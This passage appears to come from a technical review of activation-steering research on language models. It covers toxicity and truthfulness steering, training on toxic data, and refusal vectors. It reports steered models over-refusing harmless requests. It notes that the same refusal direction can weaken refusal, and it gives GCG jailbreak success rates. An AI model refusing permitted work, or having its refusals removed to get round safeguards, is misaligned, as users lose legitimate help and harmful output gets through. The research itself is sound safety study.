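Steering the MLP outputs works best for truthfulness but does not reduce toxicity. Even the best permitted setting left the model slightly more toxic than before. The pattern is the same in Llama3-8B, where ITI on the MLP outputs left toxicity at 5.62%. Taking the place that works best for toxicity and steering there for truthfulness is safer. On Gemma2-2B's attention outputs, ITI still gets about 60% of the truthfulness gain it gets on the MLP outputs.

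Even when steering is applied at the attention outputs for both tasks, the best strength is 8 for toxicity and 5 for truthfulness on Gemma2-2B, and 3 for toxicity and 1 for truthfulness on Llama3-8B. The two tasks had different selection rules, so these differences may not mean that toxicity needs stronger steering. For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. For truthfulness, they chose the strength with the highest MC1 among those that kept MMLU no more than 0.1 points below that of the better AcT method.

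The second rule makes the last column of the results table hard to interpret. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT scored 51.47% on MMLU, so ITI could go as low as 51.37%, and it scored 51.39% at the selected strength. ITI's 1.7-point loss is therefore roughly the maximum the rule allowed. We can't conclude from these results that steering for truthfulness harms general knowledge more than steering against toxicity does, even though ITI's loss on Gemma2-2B was more than three times as large for truthfulness.

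Linear-AcT comes closest to having a strength that works across concepts. In the main comparison, it got its best results at λ = 1 for both tasks and both models. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B toward seven everyday concepts, such as football and clouds, its effect also peaked near λ = 1. ITI needed a strength of about 5 to match that effect.

The best site for Linear-AcT changed with the task. For truthfulness, it did best when applied to all the normalisation layers. For toxicity, the best site was the normalisation after attention and MLP on Gemma2-2B, and the attention outputs on Llama3-8B. Reusing the toxicity site for truthfulness on Gemma2-2B would raise MC1 by 1.4 points instead of 4.95.

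### The pair of tasks again, with less data

All these methods fit each layer without accounting for how the change affects later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same team, trains all the layers together. Its method, LinEAS, still applies ωa + β to each unit. It runs toxic sentences through the steered model and non-toxic ones through the unsteered model, sorts each unit's values in both groups, and adds up the squared gaps between the two sorted lists over all units and layers. Gradient descent then adjusts every ω and β to reduce that total, so the fit in an early layer takes account of its effects on later ones.

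They repeated both tasks with either 32 or 1,024 examples. The results for two of the models show how much the amount of data matters.

| Model, examples and method | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU, toxicity (%) | MC1 (%) | MMLU, truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 53.0 | 21.2 | 53.0 |
| 32, Linear-AcT | 1.60 | 52.4 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| 32, LinEAS | 0.73 | 52.2 | 24.2 | 52.1 |
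| 1,024, Linear-AcT | 1.07 | 52.4 | 25.7 | 51.4 |
| 1,024, LinEAS | 0.95 | 51.3 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 74.3 | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| 32, Linear-AcT | 2.25 | 73.6 | 32.2 | 59.2 |
| 32, LinEAS | 1.88 | 73.6 | 40.1 | 73.9 |
| 1,024, Linear-AcT | 1.65 | 73.6 | 42.6 | 73.8 |
| 1,024, LinEAS | 1.52 | 73.4 | 39.6 | 73.9 |

With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, Linear-AcT worked acceptably against toxicity. With 32 examples for truthfulness, it reduced Gemma2-2B's MMLU accuracy to 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and made Qwen-7B less truthful. The natural strength of 1 evidently works only as well as the line that Linear-AcT fits, and 32 points can produce a bad fit. Truthfulness may need more data than toxicity, but the site could also be the cause, because Linear-AcT acted on the attention outputs in the toxicity test and on all the normalisation layers in the truthfulness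 test. LinEAS was stable in all these tests, though Linear-AcT beat it on truthfulness for every model tested when given 1,024 examples.

The paper's results on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts written to provoke toxic text, don't support the claim in their caption that, with 1,024 sentences, LinEAS beats all other methods by a large margin. Linear-AcT is slightly ahead of LinEAS on three of the four models. On the fourth, Gemma2-2B, ITI has the lowest toxicity of any steering method (2.7%, against 3.5% for LinEAS), so this 2023 method is still competitive when it has enough data.

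These experiments also give a good reason not to copy strengths from papers. Rodríguez and colleagues found that 0.5 was the best overall strength for ITI on the attention outputs, but in their earlier Activation Transport study they had chosen 8 for the same concept and the same site in Gemma2-2B. The two implementations presumably scale the vector differently, so anyone who used the 8 with the newer code would steer 16 times too strongly.

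Steering at the wrong site can make a model more toxic. On DeepSeek-7B, applying ITI to the attention outputs lowered toxic continuations from 4.3% to 2.8%, but applying it to the normalisation layers raised them to 7.2%.

CAA did badly in this test. Applied at the middle layer with a strength of 1, it did not noticeably reduce toxicity in any of the four models. Applied at every layer, it reduced DeepSeek-7B's toxicity to 0.07%, but perplexity rose above 1,000, so the output was presumably nonsense. The team used CAA's default strength without searching for a better one, so these results are stronger evidence that the strength needs tuning than that CAA itself works badly.

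The steering results can be compared with two baselines, prompting and fine-tuning. Putting the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt made three of the four models more toxic. Fine-tuning worked much better, but the team deliberately gave it an unfair advantage by rewarding the model according to the same classifier that later graded it. With 32 sentences, fine-tuning reached 0.83% toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B and 1.30% on Qwen-7B, close to LinEAS on the first model and clearly better on the second. It took about 99 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for LinEAS and 4 seconds for ITI.

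LinEAS can also learn which units to change. Adding a penalty during training for every ω that differs from 1 and every β that differs from 0 keeps most units unchanged. On Qwen-7B, steering about 1% of the units reduced toxicity as much as steering all of them, and both perplexity and MMLU improved. This fits the original finding for truthfulness that shifting a small share of the heads worked better than shifting all of them.

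### Training on toxic text to make it easier to remove

All of these experiments used existing models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained their own to find out whether the training data affect how well steering works. (Kenneth Li was also the first author of the original ITI paper.) Developers usually filter toxic text out of the training data. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this filtering makes toxicity harder to steer, because a model that has rarely seen toxic text doesn't represent it cleanly.

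The argument is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. A push along the toxicity direction v therefore also moves any concept whose direction w overlaps with it, in proportion to w·v (with both directions scaled to length 1). For example, a push of 10 against toxicity moves the other concept by 8 if the overlap is 0.8, and by 4 if it is 0.4. The paper calls a concept's largest overlap with any other concept its entanglement, which is a property of the directions rather than of the model's behaviour.

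Some overlap is unavoidable. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. The typical overlap in the trained models was about 0.8. When they made some features rare in the training data, the rarer a feature was, the more its direction overlapped with the others. Adding more examples brought the overlap down towards the average. If toxicity is rare in filtered web text, its direction should overlap heavily with those of more common concepts, and steering along it should do more damage.

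To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They then trained a probe for each attention head on 8,960 ToxiGen sentences. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan data were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. More heads also reached high accuracy, which is more relevant because ITI selects the heads with the most accurate probes.

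For steering, they fixed the number of heads at 30 out of 384 and tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They measured the damage from steering as cross-entropy on web text.

| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
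| + prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| + DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| + ITI, strength 4 | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| + ITI, strength 8 | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| + ITI, strength 12 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| + prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| + DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
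| + ITI, strength 4 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| + ITI, strength 8 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| + ITI, strength 12 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With ITI, it was less toxic than the clean model at each of the three strengths. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. With larger shares it rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The best share would probably be different for a larger model or a different dataset.

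The geometric explanation only partly fits these numbers. If the 4chan data had mainly reduced the overlap between toxicity and everything else, the same strength should do less damage to the model trained on it. The damage is equal at a strength of 4, but about twice as large for the 4chan model at 8 and 12. At 12, cross-entropy rises by 0.28 for the clean model and by 0.61 for the 4chan model, whose perplexity goes from about 14 to about 25. This may be because ITI sets the size of its shift in standard deviations. If activations vary more along a well-developed toxicity direction, the same α adds a longer vector.

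A fairer comparison is therefore between settings that do similar damage. The 4chan model at strength 8 has a cross-entropy of 2.85, and the clean model at strength 12 has one of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). At weak settings, the 4chan model does better on both tests. The evidence that toxic training data improve the trade-off between toxicity and damage is therefore good for light steering, but for stronger steering it depends on the test. The gains might be larger on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on ToxiGen sentences.

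On the clean model, prompting and fine-tuning reduce toxicity less than ITI does, except that prompting beats the weakest ITI setting on ToxiGen. But the fine-tuning used general instruction and preference data, not examples chosen to reduce toxicity, so it wasn't a strong baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, also worked much better on the model trained with 10% 4chan data, so the benefit of that data isn't specific to steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO on that model reached 13.0 with a cross-entropy of 2.73, which is both less toxic and less damaging than ITI at strength 8.

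Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model produce harmful output. Steering against toxicity at strength 12 reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the 4chan model. The toxicity vector seems to have had the effect of a refusal vector, but a model with a perplexity of 25 may sometimes fail to produce harmful output because its text is often incoherent.

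### Choosing heads that matter instead of heads that know

ITI ranks heads by how well a probe can read the concept from them, but a head can rank highly without contributing to toxic output. For instance, toxic comments are more likely to be about certain topics, so a head that tracks the topic of a sentence would predict toxicity quite well, but shifting the head's output would mostly change the topic.

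Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, replaced probe accuracy with a score based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature Z and an outcome Y,

PNS = P(Y = y if Z were z, and Y ≠ y if Z were not z)

In words, it is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and would not be toxic without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so they estimate a lower bound from ordinary data. They first compress the activations of the heads into 32 numbers, c, which are meant to capture what the heads share, such as topic and style. They then fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's activation z and the shared context c:

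y ≈ β₀ + β·z + γ·c

The head's score is

(1/2σ²) Σ [(β·z̃)² + 2(β·z̃)(γ·c̃)]

Here the sum runs over the examples, the tilde means the average has been subtracted, and σ² is the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. The first term is large if the head's own activity moves the prediction a lot once the context is in the model. The second term depends on how the head's contribution varies together with the context's.

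Calling this score "causal" is generous, because it is computed entirely from recorded activations and labels, without switching any head off. It amounts to a regression that controls for context, and its reliability depends on how well 32 numbers represent that context. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim full causal identification. They support the choice of heads with a separate experiment in which they mask heads one after another.

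They also improved the example data. For their ParaTox benchmark, they used a language model (Vicuna-13B) to paraphrase sentences, producing pairs with the same meaning, one toxic and one not. These pairs serve the same purpose as CAA's matched pairs. A third dataset, ParaDetox, contains non-toxic rewrites written by people.

The comparison covers four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The new heads reduced toxicity more than ITI's in all 12 combinations. On a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was 0.293 without steering, 0.246 with ITI and 0.220 with the new heads. The paper's headline figure of 5.34% is the largest of the 12 differences between the two methods, from 0.4345 with ITI to 0.3811 with the new heads for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox. The average difference is about half that. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs, but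 chance is unlikely to explain an improvement in all 12 combinations.

The choice of heads can also affect text quality. On the ToxiGen part of ParaTox, ITI raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 13.0 to 19.4, while the new heads left it at 13.0. Elsewhere the two were closer, and ITI had the lower perplexity in several cases. Perplexity and fluency ratings don't test knowledge or reasoning, so they can't show whether the better choice of heads also preserves a model's MMLU score.

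In a small blind test, two people rated 60 texts from Llama-3-8B. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with the new heads. These ratings agree with the classifier but add little evidence, because the difference between ITI and the new heads corresponds to about one text in 60. Selecting the new heads is also seven times faster than training a probe for every head, which may be the more dependable benefit.

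Wang and colleagues tried two further changes. The first replaces the fixed vector with one computed for each input, by averaging the differences over the most similar training pairs and mixing in some of the overall average. On Llama-3-8B with 36 heads, the best version lowered toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8, and versions that used fewer of these pairs did worse than the fixed vector. The second change fine-tunes the selected heads to concentrate toxicity more in them. This lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.220 with 18 heads and no steering, and to 0.169 with 36 heads and steering.

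A better way of choosing which heads to steer still doesn't determine how many to steer. At a strength of 5 on ParaDetox, 18 heads were a safe choice for Llama-3-8B, with a perplexity of 13.3. Steering 18 heads at the same strength in Mistral-7B raised perplexity to 72 and lowered the fluency rating to 0.30 out of 2. Mistral-7B needed only 5 heads. On Qwen-7B, doubling the strength to 10 made almost no difference with 18 or 36 heads, but it made the output more toxic with 72.

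## Repeating the method for refusal

Refusal vectors have been fairly easy to find. Deciding when to add one is harder. Adding a vector to every request works well enough against toxicity, but with refusal it makes the model decline harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Estimating the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the difference in means. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request but hasn't written anything yet. For each layer and each of these token positions, they computed

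r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on 64 held-out instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

To induce refusal, they added r at every token position in the layer it came from. They didn't need to tune the strength, because adding the unscaled difference moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. They gave the steered models 100 everyday instructions from the dataset behind the Alpaca chat model, and the models refused them. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous. The same procedure worked on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters,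 an unusually wide range for this literature. The same direction can also be used to weaken refusal, so the finding also exposes a vulnerability.

Researchers still extract refusal vectors this way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the same method and states that the difference in means performs strongly on refusal.

It is less clear what the vector represents. Chat models refuse harmful requests, so r mixes the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, separated the two using the model's mistakes. They computed a second vector from harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, minus harmless requests that it answered. The cosine similarity between this vector and the usual one was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The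 usual refusal direction therefore seems to depend heavily on harmfulness, although the vector for wrongly refused requests was also less stable.

### Eleven directions and one trade-off

Joad and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They built 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline. For each set, they computed the difference in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. Some sets contain requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others contain requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person.

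On Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, since directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more.

Steering along any of them had much the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

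| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Raising the strength of the general safety direction from 10 to 30 increases refusals by two points on harmful prompts and 34 points on harmless ones. The model already refuses nearly all the harmful prompts at strength 10, so almost all further refusals are of harmless ones. At strength 100, it refuses every prompt.

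Over-refusal rises faster with some directions than with others, but mostly they move the model along a similar curve. The direction for treating the model as a person gives 100 / 66 at strength 60, close to the general safety direction's 97 / 59 at strength 30.

These over-refusal rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the unsteered model already refused half of the harmless test prompts. The baseline is also uncertain. The unsteered models should by design refuse 50% of both kinds of prompt, but the detailed results for Llama show 44% and 26% at strength zero. The increase from strength 10 upwards is more reliable than any comparison with the unsteered model.

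The wording of the refusal does change with the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limits as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its replies treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker on Llama-3-8B, and each percentage is based on only 25 prompts.

Steering strengths didn't carry over between models. To get near-total refusal, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 on Gemma, 15 on Qwen-7B and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B, even though they had scaled every vector to length 1.

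### Amplifying one feature in Phi-3 Mini

If a difference in means mixes several things, a more precise direction might cause less over-refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft.

A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number measures how active one feature is, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini has 24,576 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

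To steer, O'Brien and colleagues clamp one feature, which means that they hold its value at a constant c. They also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the net effect on an activation x is

x′ = x + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's normal value and d is the direction that the decoder assigns to it. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, but the dependence doesn't help to separate harmful from harmless requests. If the feature is normally at 5 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, clamping it to 12 adds 7d to the first and 12d to the second. The harmless request gets the larger push.

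Their candidates were the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one unsafe request. They clamped each to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that led to the most refusals of unsafe prompts. The table shows its effect on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised ones, and on three tests unrelated to refusal.

| Treatment | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
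|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Clamping to 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 points and refusals of safe prompts by 35. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by another 5 points, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts by another 28 and lowered the MMLU score by 23.

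The drop in MMLU accuracy is the stranger result. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to MMLU, TruthfulQA or GSM8K, so the drop came from wrong answers rather than over-refusal. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the steered model chose option C far more often than any other.

The damage doesn't seem specific to refusal either. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy instead could cause even larger losses, and the model generated the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering had a similar but milder effect on Llama 3.1 8B compared with Phi-3 Mini. Refusals rose from 59.8% to 80.0% on unsafe prompts and from 3.1% to 11.9% on safe ones, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

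The search for a feature may have made over-refusal worse than necessary, because it rewarded refusals of unsafe prompts without penalising refusals of safe ones. In the 250-prompt sample, the chosen feature made the model refuse 97% of unsafe prompts and 65% of safe ones. The runner-up separated the two much better, at 84% and 18%. On the full test, the runner-up raised refusals of safe prompts only to 19.5%, but the MMLU score still fell to 57.5%, so a more selective feature didn't prevent the capability loss. The selected layer was also the one where the autoencoder was most accurate, which may not be the best layer for controlling refusal.

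Gentle steering looked much better against GCG, the automated search for harmful prompts. Clamping both features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. However, O'Brien and colleagues generated the attacks against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could search against the steered one would probably do better.

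Sparse autoencoders may also explain the similar trade-offs that Joad and colleagues found. For each of their 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones. At the layer they steered in Gemma, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. If the directions act mainly through these shared features, we would expect them to have similar effects. Some of the overlap may be there because nearly all the categories drew their harmless prompts from the same pool.

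### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, leave the push itself alone and control when it happens. They use two vectors. The behaviour vector v pushes toward refusal, and the condition vector c detects the kind of request. The rule is

h′ = h + f(s)αv

where h is the activation and s measures how closely h lines up with c. The function f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. To get s, they project h onto c and take the cosine similarity between h and its projection. For example, if c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 0.6. With θ = 0.5, the model gets the push. If h is (1, 4), s is about 0.24 and nothing happens. (In practice they also apply a nonlinear function to the projection.)

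The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply, which makes 10,000 pairs. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones.
2. Compute the vectors. They averaged activations over the opening of the reply for v, and over the whole prompt for c. Instead of subtracting one mean from the other, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most.
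3. Choose the settings. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. They chose the layers and strength for v by hand.
4. Run the model. It checks the condition once, while processing the prompt. If the condition holds, it adds v for every token of the reply.

Users can choose whether to steer above or below the threshold, because harmful prompts can be less similar to c than harmless ones. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model with little safety training, the best rule was to steer whenever the similarity s at layer 7 was below 0.048.

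Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 everyday instructions. Each cell gives the refusal rates without steering, with constant steering and with conditional steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
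| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |

Conditional steering keeps most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and removes nearly all the over-refusal. If the detector's errors are unrelated to which requests the model would refuse anyway, we can use these refusal rates to estimate how often it triggers steering. For Hermes 2 Pro, the estimate is about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones.

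The test was probably easy for the detector. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests, such as naming two countries that use the euro. The harmful training prompts may also closely resemble the test prompts from Sorry-Bench, because a language model wrote them as variations on prompts from that benchmark.

The same mechanism can combine conditions, for example to refuse a request if it involves hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which could suit a health assistant. This worked better for topics that differ more in meaning from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech prompts was more effective than restricting it to legal questions.

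### The cost of false alarms

A detector's false alarms matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Without steering, the model refuses 60% of harmful and 1% of harmless requests. With the push, it refuses 98% of either kind. The detector catches 90% of harmful requests, and its false alarm rate is either 5% or 0.5%. (All these rates are invented.)

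| Steering | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 99 |
| Constant | 98 | 9,702 |
| Conditional, 5% false alarms | 94 | 579 |
| Conditional, 0.5% false alarms | 94 | 147 |

With a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flags 495 harmless requests, and the model refuses 485 of them. It also refuses 94 of the other 9,405, for a total of 579. Compared with no steering, the service blocks 34 more harmful requests and refuses 480 more harmless ones, or about 14 for each additional harmful request blocked. With a 0.5% false alarm rate, the ratio is about 1.4 to 1. A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but the detector then misses more harmful requests.

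False alarms also limit how much capability loss a condition can prevent. The strongest steering in Phi-3 Mini lowered its MMLU accuracy by 33 points. If equally damaging steering were applied to 5% of harmless questions, average accuracy would fall by about 1.6 points.

If a detector is this good, one could return a stock refusal whenever it fires instead of steering. Steering makes more sense if it is weak enough that the model can still either comply or refuse. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest steering only on borderline prompts where a separate classifier is uncertain.

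In practice, false alarms are also probably concentrated on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a question from the XSTest benchmark. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *PatchBench*. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, they generated 19 harmful variants, five harmless prompts with the same structure and five that reuse the alarming words. A good intervention should make the model refuse the harmful variants and answer the ten harmless prompts.

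Researchers tested constant steering, conditional steering and two newer methods on four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Strong refusal of harmful variants of prompts could come with severe over-refusal of the harmless ones, even when MMLU accuracy hardly changed. So neither a good MMLU score nor a low refusal rate on everyday instructions is enough to show that refusal steering is selective.

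The two newer methods in that test, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, vary the steering with the input instead of switching it on or off. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes AdaSteer as adjusting the strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for rejection, and AlphaSteer as learning a steering adjustment under a constraint meant to leave harmless inputs unaffected. *ALTSTEER*'s own method also steers the model toward a constructive alternative after the refusal.

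### Two vectors instead of one

The extraction step is nearly the same for refusal as for truthfulness, apart from the examples, and it doesn't need many examples. When Joad and colleagues increased the number of prompts the model should refuse from 32 per category to as many as 128, refusal rates on Gemma changed by at most 4 percentage points.

Adding the vector on every prompt does not carry over to refusal, which needs a second vector to detect the requests the model should refuse. The same tools can extract this second vector, but it needs its own layer, threshold and direction of comparison. These settings vary between models. Lee and colleagues found that useful thresholds on Hermes 2 Pro were between 0 and 0.1, while on Zephyr, a model of similar size, the harmfulness condition worked best between 0.4 and 0.6.

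A conditional push also needs extra code to check activations whenever the model runs, because it can't simply be written into the model's weights as ITI's constant shift can.

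## How stronger steering damages a model

Conditional steering affects fewer prompts, but it still applies at full strength to any prompt that triggers it. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model's MMLU score nearly halved because it gave wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. Steering toward one behaviour can cause this kind of damage in three ways. It can make words linked to the concept more likely than the correct ones, it can disturb other features that lie in a similar direction, and, when strong, it can move activations outside the range that occurred during training.

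### Crowding out the correct word

At its last step, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidates. The correct token leads by 2 logits, and each unit of steering strength adds 1 logit to a token linked to the concept. The probability of the concept token is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − α))

| Strength α | Concept token | Correct token | Cross-entropy on the correct token |
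|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

If the model always picks the most likely token, its answer doesn't change until α passes 2, even though cross-entropy rises from the start. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore hold steady at first and then drop quickly. It drops first on questions where the correct token has only a narrow lead. With a lead of 6 logits instead of 2, the correct token would still have a probability of 0.88 at α = 4.

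Longer answers have more steps that can go wrong. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting ten steps right falls from 90% to 60%. This may be why Phi-3 Mini lost more accuracy on GSM8K's multi-step problems than on MMLU.

Crowding out can't be the whole explanation, though, because then steering away from a rare concept would do almost no damage. If insults have a total probability of 0.001 at some point in a text, removing them frees only 0.001 for the other tokens. But in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the strongest steering against toxicity raised the clean model's cross-entropy by 0.28, far more than losing a few rare words could explain.

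### Disturbing other features

Steering also moves an activation along any other feature whose direction overlaps with the steering vector. If the push has length 20 and the feature's cosine with the steering vector is 0.3, the activation moves by 20 × 0.3 = 6 along that feature. Reversing the push reverses this movement without changing its size, so steering away from a concept disturbs other features as much as steering toward it.

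Whether changing a feature's value by 6 matters depends on how much that value normally varies. If it normally varies by about 2, steering moves it three times as far as its usual variation. If it normally varies by 30, the change is probably harmless.

Two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers overlap very little, with a typical cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The same push would move a feature with that much overlap by only 0.3. The features most at risk are therefore those that overlap with the steering vector by much more than chance. This fits the original ITI experiments, where pushing attention heads a long way in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B.

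### Leaving the normal range

A model's later layers are trained only on activations that arise when it processes text, and these fill a small part of the activation space. Xu, Wu and colleagues assume in *Why Steering Works* (2026) that these activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. Weak steering keeps the activation close to the surface, but strong steering usually moves it off, and the later layers then have to process an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

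To separate the intended effect from the damage, they give the model a prompt with two matched replies, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these replies probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Preference measures how strongly the model favours one of the two replies over the other. Utility measures how likely it is to give either of them instead of something else, such as gibberish. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two replies from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.018 and 0.002. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, as intended, but the model is now half as likely to give either reply.

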